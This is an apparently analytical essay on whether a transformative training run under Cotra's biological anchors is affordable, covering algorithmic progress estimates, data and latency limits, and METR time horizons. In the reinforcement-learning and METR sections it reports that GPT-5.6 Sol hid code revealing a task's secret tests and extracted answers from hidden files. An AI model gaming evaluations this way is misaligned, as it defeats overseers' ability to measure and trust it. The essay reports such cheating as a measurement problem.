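Some economic models suggest that the world should already be investing far more. In Epoch AI's GATE model, additional compute lets AI do a growing share of all work, which raises output and pays for still more compute. The model implies that the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI today, more than a fifth of world output. Epoch AI calls this result dubious. Real investors don't know how much work additional compute will automate, and GATE doesn't explicitly include the years it takes to build factories and power plants. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to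 raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

GATE is still useful for seeing what would happen if investors became confident that more compute would automate more work. They would then have reason to spend well over 1% of GDP. But at today's prices, about 10^18 FLOP per dollar, even $25 trillion spent on a single run would buy only about 2.5 × 10^31 raw FLOP, which is more than the short-horizon median but less than a millionth of the long-horizon median.

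A government might pay for a run without expecting revenue. The Manhattan Project and Apollo, the precedents for Cotra's ceiling, each cost less than 1% of GDP a year on average. A run at her ceiling would use up 1% of GDP in under a year, and buying its hardware would cost about 4%, so it would be a larger commitment than either project. Spending on that scale is conceivable, because AI investment worldwide already equals 3% of US GDP each year, but that money comes from many companies and pays for equipment with many uses.

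The Manhattan Project is a closer comparison than Apollo, because most of its money went into factories that kept producing uranium and plutonium after the first bombs. A national data center would also remain useful after one training run. Both projects had a rival to beat. Without one, political support can disappear quickly. NASA's budget began to fall three years before the first Moon landing, even though Apollo was on course to succeed.

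## How fast better algorithms lower the compute required

If conventional chips reached their efficiency limit, Cotra's spending ceiling for 2100 would cover the long-horizon run with algorithms 250 times as efficient as those of 2020, and the evolution run with algorithms 250,000 times as efficient. At the recent pace of improvement in language models, algorithms would reach the smaller gain within several years and the larger one within a decade or two. But estimates of that pace differ more than tenfold, and much of the improvement may not apply to either run.

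### Measuring the gain

To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers pick a level of performance, such as a test score, and compare how much compute developers needed to reach it in different years. If reaching that level took 10^22 FLOP in 2020 and 10^21 in 2022, efficiency rose tenfold in two years. Better training data counts as an algorithmic gain on this measure because it also lets developers reach the same score with less compute.

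The answer depends on which score the researchers pick. Suppose that a method from 2015 and a method from 2020 need these amounts of compute:

| Test score | 2015 method (FLOP) | 2020 method (FLOP) | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^18 | 10^17 | 10-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 20 | 10^20 | 10^18 | 100-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 30 | 10^22 | 10^19 | 1,000-fold | 4-fold |
| 40 | Never gets there | 10^20 | No finite number | No finite number |

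When a new method makes better use of extra compute than an old one, its advantage grows with the score used to compare them. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes the problem this creates for measuring progress in image recognition research. If the score is easy to reach, the old method would soon have got there anyway with more compute, so better algorithms seem to have added little. If the score is hard to reach, there may be no clear limit to the compute the old method would need, so better algorithms seem to account for almost all of the progress.

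Small samples also make estimates of algorithmic progress less reliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after Grok 4 and which performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A trend line through those two models implies that better algorithms lower the compute required by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, each year.

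### Why Cotra expected slower progress

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander compares Cotra's forecast, and a later one by Tom Davidson, with figures that John Crox compiled in 2025 from Epoch AI's data. The forecasters expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Algorithms improved about threefold a year where they had expected 1.3-fold. Raw compute grew 3.6-fold, against the 2.8-fold that their other numbers imply. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms account for about three quarters of the miss. (Crox's figure for raw compute is below the fivefold growth that Epoch measured, perhaps because he also used projections for the next few years.)

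Cotra's main evidence, the 44-fold fall in the compute needed for image recognition, came from one study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. By her account, they retrained six leading models dating from 2012 to 2019 and stopped each when it matched AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The gain works out at about 1.7-fold a year. She also drew on Paul Christiano's summary of an older survey of six fields, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. She then assumed a slower rate, partly because a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

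That adjustment explains less than a third of her error, since even the unadjusted study gave only 1.7-fold a year. Alexander blames the task, matching AlexNet, which had become easy by 2019. The study therefore resembles the top row of the table above. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* uses a later estimate for image recognition, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, of 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5-fold) a year. This is close to the rate for language models, which suggests that the easy target misled Cotra more than the use of images instead of text.

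In his 2023 model for Open Philanthropy, Davidson assumed, like Cotra, that developers would scale up present methods. But he also modeled AI systems taking over a growing share of the work of improving chips and algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster. This addition moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch's growth rates into the model, it gave 2030.

Crox seems to have changed more than the growth rates. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which appears to be his analysis, also uses estimates of how well current AI systems can automate a small fraction of R&D tasks. Its growth figures are about 12-fold a year, against 2.5-fold in Davidson's original, which differs somewhat from the figures Alexander gives. Cotra was clearly too pessimistic about algorithms in the 2020s, but the 2030 date probably also depends on the automation estimates.

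### What the newer estimates measure

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), whose data stop in 2023 and cover only the initial training on text. The paper starts from a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its number of parameters and amount of training data. It then supposes that each year's progress has the same effect as adding parameters and data. The 140-fold gain between 2020 and 2025 extends this trend beyond the paper's data.

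Parker Whitfill, now at METR, pointed out that the method treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date, although some have better algorithms and data than others. If the developers with the most compute also have the best algorithms and data, it is hard to tell from a statistical fit which of these advantages made a model better. Epoch AI says algorithmic progress might be as much as nine times slower than originally estimated.

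To avoid relying on any single test, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability. They then had to work out how much ability extra compute buys when the methods stay the same. For this they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the members of a family differ in size but share their algorithms and data. On average, ability rose by 0.168 each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Among the leading models, better methods added 0.297 a year at fixed compute. The yearly gain is therefore

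e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) = 5.9,

or about sixfold. The value of 0.168 is the weak point. The two older Llama families imply gains of fourfold and fivefold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. Their full range runs from 1-fold, which means no progress at all, to 50-fold.

Much higher figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. It estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given ability falls after one developer has reached it. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median reduction across levels of ability was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was about 60-fold. Results for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. One critic, commenting on the full post, took that spread as a sign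 that the method was unreliable, but still expected a 13-fold reduction over the following year.

Matching an existing model is easier than building the first one, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of a model called BERT for 3% of the training compute, but which could only be made after BERT had been trained. A developer attempting a 10^38 FLOP run would have no larger model to copy, so MIRI's rates are weak evidence of what that run would cost.

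| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Initial training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Ability across 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including reinforcement learning | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

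Epoch's tenfold figure is Anson Ho's personal best guess, which he warns might change from day to day. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known estimates that agree much more closely, with halving times of six to eight months. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and another comes from the falling prices of open models.

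A simpler measure is the time needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that this time fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But GPT-2's level is now an easy target, as AlexNet's was in 2019.

### Gains that appear only in large runs

A tenfold gain every year would have made DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which is almost six years older. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. He thinks part of the gain comes from better data and part from a few older inventions that help more as models grow.

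Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the second explanation by putting old components back into a small modern language model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. The estimate they were trying to explain was a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

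They then trained both designs at several sizes. The transformer, on which nearly all current language models rely, made better use of extra compute than the LSTM did. At an easy level of prediction error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and at a harder level 29 times as much. They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

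| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| Better division of compute between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year |

At 10^16 FLOP, the same changes would have been worth only about 20-fold.

The extrapolation is large, because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 had 6,000 times as many. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked in historical data for signs that progress favored large runs and judged the effect negligible. Cunningham and colleagues consider the new evidence for it conclusive, while Ho is reluctant to rely so heavily on one paper. The direction of the effect seems well supported to me, but the 352-fold figure could easily be wrong by a large factor.

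If Gundlach and colleagues are right, measured algorithmic progress can continue without any new ideas. They imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same modern design. The models' advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year only because the models get bigger, while their advantage over a plain transformer stays at twofold.

This matters for Cotra's estimates because their base year is 2020, when developers already had the transformer. Only the gains in the last two rows of the table could have come after that, and together they multiply to less than tenfold. A threefold gain every year from 2020 to 2023 would have multiplied to 27-fold. The difference may come from better data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. They also left out reinforcement learning and everything since 2023.

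### Whether the gains apply to the two largest runs

Epoch AI includes a "domain transfer multiplier" in its forecasting model because algorithms for a transformative model might improve faster or slower than algorithms for recognising images. The same doubt applies to language models. It matters for the long-horizon formula, which multiplies the operations needed for each second of experience by the length of a lesson and the number of lessons.

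Research on language models has probably lowered the compute needed to run a model. A mixture-of-experts model, for instance, uses only part of its network for each token. Better data may also reduce the number of training examples a model needs. But a language model learns from each token immediately, so progress in language models isn't evidence that developers can shorten training examples that each last a year.

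One of the gains since 2020 might even raise Cotra's estimate. Chinchilla scaling, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, uses compute more efficiently by training smaller models on more data. Cotra sets the size of her network by comparison with the brain, so a developer who kept that size could not save compute this way. A common rule of thumb from the Chinchilla work is 20 tokens per parameter, whereas her central inputs give about two lessons per parameter. If the newer ratio applied to lessons of any length, it would raise her estimate up to tenfold. For all these reasons, the full 140-fold gain looks too high for the long-horizon run.

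The evolution figure of 10^41 FLOP counts the computation animal nervous systems performed while natural selection searched for intelligence, which doesn't depend on how efficiently we train language models. A better search method than natural selection would lower the figure, and Yudkowsky argues that gradient descent already is one. The saving could be far more than 250,000-fold, but trends in language models can't measure it, so reducing the figure by their yearly gains makes little sense.

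Suppose for the sake of argument that the gains did carry over in full and never slowed down. Counting from 2020, algorithms would reach the required efficiency in these years:

| Gain per year | 250-fold (long horizon) | 250,000-fold (evolution) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (Cotra's rate for both anchors) | 2036 | 2056 |
| 2.1-fold | 2027 | 2037 |
| 3-fold | 2025 | 2031 |
| 6-fold | 2023 | 2027 |
| 10-fold | 2022 | 2025 |

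Every date falls long before 2100, so the disagreement about yearly rates hardly affects affordability this century. Affordability depends more on how much of the gain carries over and how large the gain can get.

Some gains have obvious limits. Cunningham and colleagues note that a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency, although other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. Progress slowed in older fields of computing. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) reports that researchers improved 34% of the known families of algorithms in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades. Some of those algorithms may already have been as good as mathematics allows, or researchers may have used up the easy ideas.

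The human brain shows that better algorithms could, in principle, need far less compute. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10^24 operations by age 32, 14 orders of magnitude below the long-horizon figure, and people learn to carry out projects that last for years. But a baby's brain starts with a design that evolved over a very long time, and nobody knows how to write that design down. Neither the trend nor the brain supports a particular limit, so Cotra's caps of 10,000-fold and 100,000-fold remain guesses.

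### Research needs compute too

Researchers improve algorithms by testing ideas, which takes a great deal of compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a team at the University of Chicago, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, an idea that works only in large runs may look useless in a small one.

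Progress could continue after budgets level off if researchers can make up for missing compute by thinking harder, but not if every idea needs a large experiment. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which is true by looking at how AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive and suggest that companies give teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare the results. As a cheaper test, they propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

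*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress. Compute and METR's task time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Under this assumption, that means the time horizon must grow in proportion to compute, so a slowdown in compute would slow progress both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress.

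If budgets only keep pace with the economy while chips improve 49% a year, compute grows by 0.19 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.70. If algorithms slowed in the same proportion, their threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 1.35-fold. By a rough calculation, algorithms would then improve about 2,300-fold from 2026 to the early 2050s, when conventional chips would reach their limit. With the 140-fold gain up to 2025, the total would be roughly 300,000-fold. That would give the long-horizon run a margin of more than a thousandfold to cover gains that don't carry over, but leave the evolution run with almost no margin.

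Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to hope that progress would continue despite a severe compute shortage. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent.

### AI systems as researchers

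AI systems could relieve a shortage of researchers, though not a shortage of compute. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems do more research, and the research produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep speeding up even if companies added no staff or compute. Each round has to produce enough new research to make up for ideas getting harder to find:

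return to research × research gained from ability × ability gained from algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have research staff and experimental compute. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the combined benchmark scale that Ho and Denain helped develop. Gaining one point on the index takes about 15% more efficiency, so the last term is about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

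Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, which is well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the effect. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would be only about 4% a point. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to grow as AI takes over more of the work.

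The finding that the loop is not yet self-sustaining depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, which is disputed. If they have been improving sixfold a year while research inputs tripled, the threshold falls to about 9%, and at tenfold it falls to about 7%. The engineers' estimate would then roughly meet or exceed it. But if much of the measured progress came from larger training runs, research achieved less and the threshold should be higher. Ho considers both corrections in Epoch AI's newsletter and ends up thinking a runaway loop is less likely than he previously believed, though still possible.

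So far, AI agents doing research seem to run out of ideas quickly. METR had agents work on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars' worth of work. Returns to human labor fell much more slowly, and each 1% speedup cost an estimated $2,500. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence for a general rule.

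Progress can also stall if AI makes only part of a training run more efficient. Suppose two processes each use half of the run's compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process a thousand times as efficient, the run still needs just over half as much compute as before.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are quick to check, as in programming and mathematics. The long-horizon run is expensive because some results take months or years to arrive. An AI system testing whether a new method learns such tasks better would have to wait for those results too, unless it found a quicker test that predicts them. AI systems that could cut the compute requirement by a factor of thousands without human help would probably be close to transformative already, so nobody would need the long-horizon run to build transformative AI.

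## Whether data, training tasks and training time hold progress back

A developer who could afford 10^38 FLOP would still need data to train on, a way to score the model's attempts, and enough time to finish. Spending more on chips does little to meet these needs. With current training methods, developers would run out of both data and time well before reaching 10^38 FLOP. But models trained with far less compute have learned to do work that takes a person many hours, which is a reason to doubt that anyone needs a run that large.

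### How much data there is

Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits on training by 2030 estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, excluding duplicates. (The study's summary gives the unit as words, but its calculations use tokens.) The total could range from 100 trillion for existing collections to 3,000 trillion with private data. Developers have used only a small part of this. According to Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, two 2025 models, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, used 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens.

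The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the size of the run that a dataset can support. With D tokens, the model has D/20 parameters, and training takes six operations per parameter per token:

FLOP = 6 × (D ÷ 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

For 500 trillion tokens, that is about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Images and video could roughly double the data. Epoch counts about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online, and assumes an efficient model could encode an image or a second of video in 22 tokens.

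After allowing for growth, filtering and repetition, Epoch expects between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion usable tokens by 2030, enough for training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Epoch reaches the upper token estimate by combining several favorable guesses. It starts with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video, assumes the total doubles by 2030, discards 80% as poor quality, and counts the rest ten times to allow for repeated training.

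A run of 10^38 FLOP is half a million times larger than even the top of that range. By the 20-token rule, it would need about 2 × 10^19 tokens, roughly 900 times Epoch's highest figure. At three tokens a second, the long-horizon run's 650 trillion year-long lessons come to 6 × 10^22 tokens, or three million times Epoch's highest figure.

These run sizes are all measured in raw computation, without adjusting for better algorithms. If the 140-fold gain in algorithms since 2020 applied in full, the top of Epoch's range would be equivalent to about 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is the medium-horizon median.

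Newer sparse designs, such as mixture-of-experts models, need more training data per active parameter than ordinary models. Measurements cited by Nesov suggest that a model using an eighth of its network at a time should train on about three times as many tokens per active parameter, and one using a thirty-second should train on six times as many. A likely reason is that each token trains only the part of the network it passes through. Meta found 40 tokens per parameter best for its largest Llama 3 model, which was not sparse, so Nesov suggests 240 per active parameter for a very sparse one.

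| Data | Tokens | Run at 20 tokens per parameter | Run at 240 tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexed web, read once | 5 × 10^14 | 8 × 10^28 FLOP | 6 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Indexed web, read five times | 2.5 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^30 FLOP | 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Top of Epoch's range for 2030 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^32 FLOP | 10^31 FLOP |

The largest existing data center could perform about 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP in under four months. Training a very sparse model with that much compute would already require more text than the indexed web contains, unless the model trained on some text more than once.

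### Repeating data and generating more

Nesov cites a 2023 study in which training on the same data about five times was nearly as good as having five times as much fresh data, and up to 15 passes still helped somewhat. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) looked for ways to get more out of each token. She trained small models on a billion tokens until further passes stopped helping. The largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached that limit after 8 passes with an ordinary large batch (the amount of data a model processes between adjustments to its parameters). Smaller batches raised the limit to 20 passes. Mixing the documents differently on each pass and changing how the model stores its vocabulary raised it to 32.

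*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined repeating the data with using larger models and averaging the outputs of several models. In experiments with 200 million tokens, the best recipe needed 5.17 times less data than the baseline. Even if the same saving held at any scale, a 10^38 FLOP run would still need well over a hundred times more data than Epoch's highest figure, which already assumes ten passes. The saving might also be smaller for very large datasets. One commenter on Nesov's post suspected that such datasets already explain the same ideas many times in different words, so a second pass would add less than in small experiments.

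Developers can also train models on synthetic data, which is data written by a model. This works best where an answer is easier to check than to produce. For example, a model can write many versions of a program, and the developer can keep those that pass a set of tests.

Epoch estimates that training on synthetic data would roughly double the cost of a run. Suppose the model that writes the data took a tenth as much compute to train as the new one will. It then has about a third as many parameters, because the best model size grows with the square root of compute. Writing a token takes two operations per parameter. Reasoning step by step makes writing ten times as expensive, but in Epoch's estimate it raises the quality to that of a model trained with ten times the compute. For each parameter of the new model, the cost per token is therefore

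2 × 10 ÷ 3.2 = 6.3 operations to write it, and 6 operations to train on it.

Epoch calls this very speculative. DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to simulate games for AlphaGo Zero, its self-taught Go program, as to train it. At that ratio, a 10^38 FLOP training run would need about 10^40 FLOP in total. Training on a model's own output can also make later models worse, and if the checks on that output are imperfect, extra compute may stop improving the data.

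### Training on tasks with checkable answers

Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score. The model attempts each task several times, the program scores the attempts, and training then makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. A developer has to build an environment for this, with a task, a scoring program, and a setting in which the model can act, such as a copy of a software project.

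The scorer has to be hard to cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed one task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted the expected answer from hidden files. METR was evaluating the model, but in training, a scorer with the same flaws would reward the model for exploiting them.

One of Karnofsky's readers proposed employing 2,000 professionals for five years each. If each of them built one environment a week, they would finish about 500,000 in total. Each environment would then have to provide more than a billion different year-long lessons to supply the 650 trillion in Cotra's central estimate.

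In 2025, Nesov found no public evidence that this kind of training scaled beyond a modest amount or carried over far beyond competition mathematics and programming. In an experiment he cited, models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when both had only a few tries at each problem. The original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 tries, depending on the test. This suggests that the training had mostly made the models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally.

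Results since then make a low ceiling on programming and mathematics look unlikely. Developers also improved the underlying models, though, so it is hard to say how much reinforcement learning contributed. Progress on work that is hard to check is less convincing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest evaluations in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays an account of the results. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

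*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on valuable work in fields such as chip design, law and finance. The best model scored 12%, which is low but hard to interpret without knowing how well human professionals would do.

Reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as it is when choosing a research direction. The long-horizon estimate assumes that learning this sort of ability requires year-long training examples.

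### Fitting a year into a training run

At present rates of progress, a training run longer than about nine months isn't worthwhile. If a developer wants to train on tasks whose results take a year, the model and its environment have to run faster than real time, or the run will end before the first result arrives.

How much faster the simulation must run depends on how many times the developer adjusts the model. Each adjustment should use results from the latest version of the model, so the adjustments have to happen one after another. The reinforcement learning experiments that Nesov cites used up to 450 adjustments. In a nine-month run, that leaves about 15 hours for each, so a simulated year would have to pass 600 times faster than a real one. With 10,000 adjustments, a simulated year would have to pass in 39 minutes, about 13,000 times faster than a real one.

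A brain-sized network may be unable to act that quickly, however many chips it runs on, because each of its layers has to wait for the one before. A rule that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) fitted to published models in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* would give a network with 3 × 10^14 parameters about 700 layers. Each layer involves four multiplications of large blocks of numbers, one after another. Epoch estimates that each multiplication takes at least 13.7 millionths of a second, including communication between the chips in one server. One pass through the network would then take at least about 0.04 seconds.

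If the model needed one pass for each second of experience, it could run only about 25 times faster than real time. At one pass every ten seconds, the slowest rate Cotra considered, it could run 250 times faster than real time. A year of experience would then take about a day and a half, so nine months would allow about 190 adjustments. To get through all 650 trillion lessons, the developer would have to run more than three trillion copies of the model at once.

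Faster chips or networks with fewer layers would help, but the model's environment has to speed up too, and a real clinical trial or company can't run 250 times faster. A developer could instead score the model on early signs of success, such as whether a project is on schedule after a week. If those signs were reliable, the effective horizon would be a week instead of a year, and the compute requirement would fall about fiftyfold.

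### The latency wall

Delays between chips limit the size of a run even when the feedback is immediate. Epoch calls this limit the latency wall. The basic relation is

shortest possible run = number of adjustments × number of layers × delay per layer

During training, data passes through each layer once forwards and once backwards, which doubles the delay to about 110 millionths of a second. In one example, Epoch rounds this up to 120, assumes batches of 60 million tokens (thought to be GPT-4's batch size) and allows nine months for training. The largest possible model then has 700 trillion parameters and trains on 14 quadrillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Its parameters are adjusted about 230 million times, and with some 830 layers each adjustment takes a tenth of a second. If the chips that must exchange results are spread over many servers, the delay per layer rises to about 400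 millionths of a second and the limit falls to 7 × 10^30 FLOP.

After allowing for uncertainty, Epoch puts the wall at 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP. For a three-month run, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, whose measurements Epoch uses, expect efficiency to start falling at about 10^28 FLOP and think runs above about 10^31 are infeasible. These are all raw figures, and buying more chips doesn't raise them. Under the assumptions of Epoch's worked example, a 10^38 FLOP run would take about 10,000 years.

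The most promising way past the limit is to use larger batches, so that the model needs fewer adjustments. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the direction in which to adjust the parameters. Beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, the estimate is accurate enough that adding more data to the batch hardly improves it.

The limit therefore depends heavily on how fast the critical batch size grows. *Power Lines* (2025) cites a fit in which it rises roughly with the square root of training data. By a rough calculation with the same delays, that would raise the nine-month limit to about 5 × 10^34 FLOP, and a 10^38 FLOP run would take about 15 years. But the fit comes from a model with 302 million parameters, and the calculation ignores every limit except delay. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that better connections between chips could make runs at most a hundred times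 larger. Going further would require larger batches or wider networks with fewer layers, which they say may be difficult.

Repeating data makes the time problem worse, because repetition works best with small batches. Min considers a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of unique data. Her fitted curves imply that the model would keep improving for 214 passes over the data, which would take 9 × 10^26 FLOP, less than twice the largest run with a published estimate. The run would use only 6,144 H100 chips but need 340 million adjustments at about two seconds each, or 22.6 years. Spreading each copy of the model over more chips might cut that to six years. Min calls the example illustrative, since it extends her results to a model almost fifty times larger than any she trained.

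*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that the real limit on this kind of training may be the number of adjustments made to the model, and that a model can keep improving by reusing a dataset that is large and varied enough. If so, a shortage of text is less serious than it looks, but training time runs short sooner.

### What present systems show about the long-horizon estimate

These limits would matter less if a model could learn to do long tasks without training on them. The best evidence on this comes from METR's task time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR times people on a set of tasks, has each model attempt every task about eight times, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time.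 The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. This measure of what a finished model can do is different from Cotra's effective horizon length, which concerns how much experience each lesson in training must cover.

The 50% horizon was a few minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put it at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since 2024 it has doubled faster, about every four months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts it at at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026. The measurements are fairly stable, as most results fell within the earlier margins of error when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models in January with a new set of tasks.

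Cotra's formula can be used to estimate how much compute these models would have needed if each lesson had to be as long as the tasks they can now do. Developers don't publish the sizes of their best models, so this example assumes a trillion parameters. Such a model performs about 6 × 10^12 operations per subjective second and needs 7 × 10^12 lessons. If each lesson lasted 16 hours, training would take 2 × 10^30 FLOP. The largest run with a published estimate is about 30 times smaller than that if all the algorithmic gains since 2020 are counted, and nearly 5,000 times smaller if none are. A 30-fold gap is small for a calculation this rough, but the comparison does suggest that models learned long tasks mostly from shorter lessons.

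The trend is stronger evidence. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, or about 2.2-fold in the four months the horizon takes to double. Seven more doublings would take the horizon from 16 hours to about 2,000, a working year. Over that time, effective compute would grow from about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020 terms, the size of the largest published run, to about 1.5 × 10^31. The long-horizon median, 10^38 FLOP, is nearly seven million times larger. If the horizon doubled every seven months, as it used to, effective compute would reach about 9 × 10^32 FLOP. If the trend holds, models will be able to do year-long software tasks half the time long before anybody can afford 10^38 FLOP.

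AI might also have very large effects before it can handle year-long tasks. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander cites the forecasting group AI Futures, which guessed that AI systems would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before they could seriously speed up their own improvement. He warns that the matching figure on METR's scale might be quite different.

There is little sign so far that data, training tasks or training time are holding the leading developers back. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined one of them. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and was confident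 that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It saw no significant bottleneck to further progress. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Why METR's measurements don't settle the matter

A 50% success rate is too low for many kinds of work. At an 80% success rate, Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was about four hours. A project of ten 16-hour stages, each with a 50% chance of success, would succeed about once in a thousand attempts unless the model noticed and fixed its mistakes.

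METR also had few long tasks to test models on. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours and all involved software or research. Even with the revised set, METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how METR treated its attempts to exploit flaws in the tests, and METR detected more of these attempts than for any other public model tested the same way.

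Horizons are much shorter for real work inside AI companies than on METR's benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used data from Google and OpenAI on how often their own AI systems succeed at tasks that staff give them. At 80% success, he puts the horizon at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long. Some of the difference comes from how METR times people. Its testers are skilled programmers, but an expert who already knows the particular field might finish up to ten times faster.

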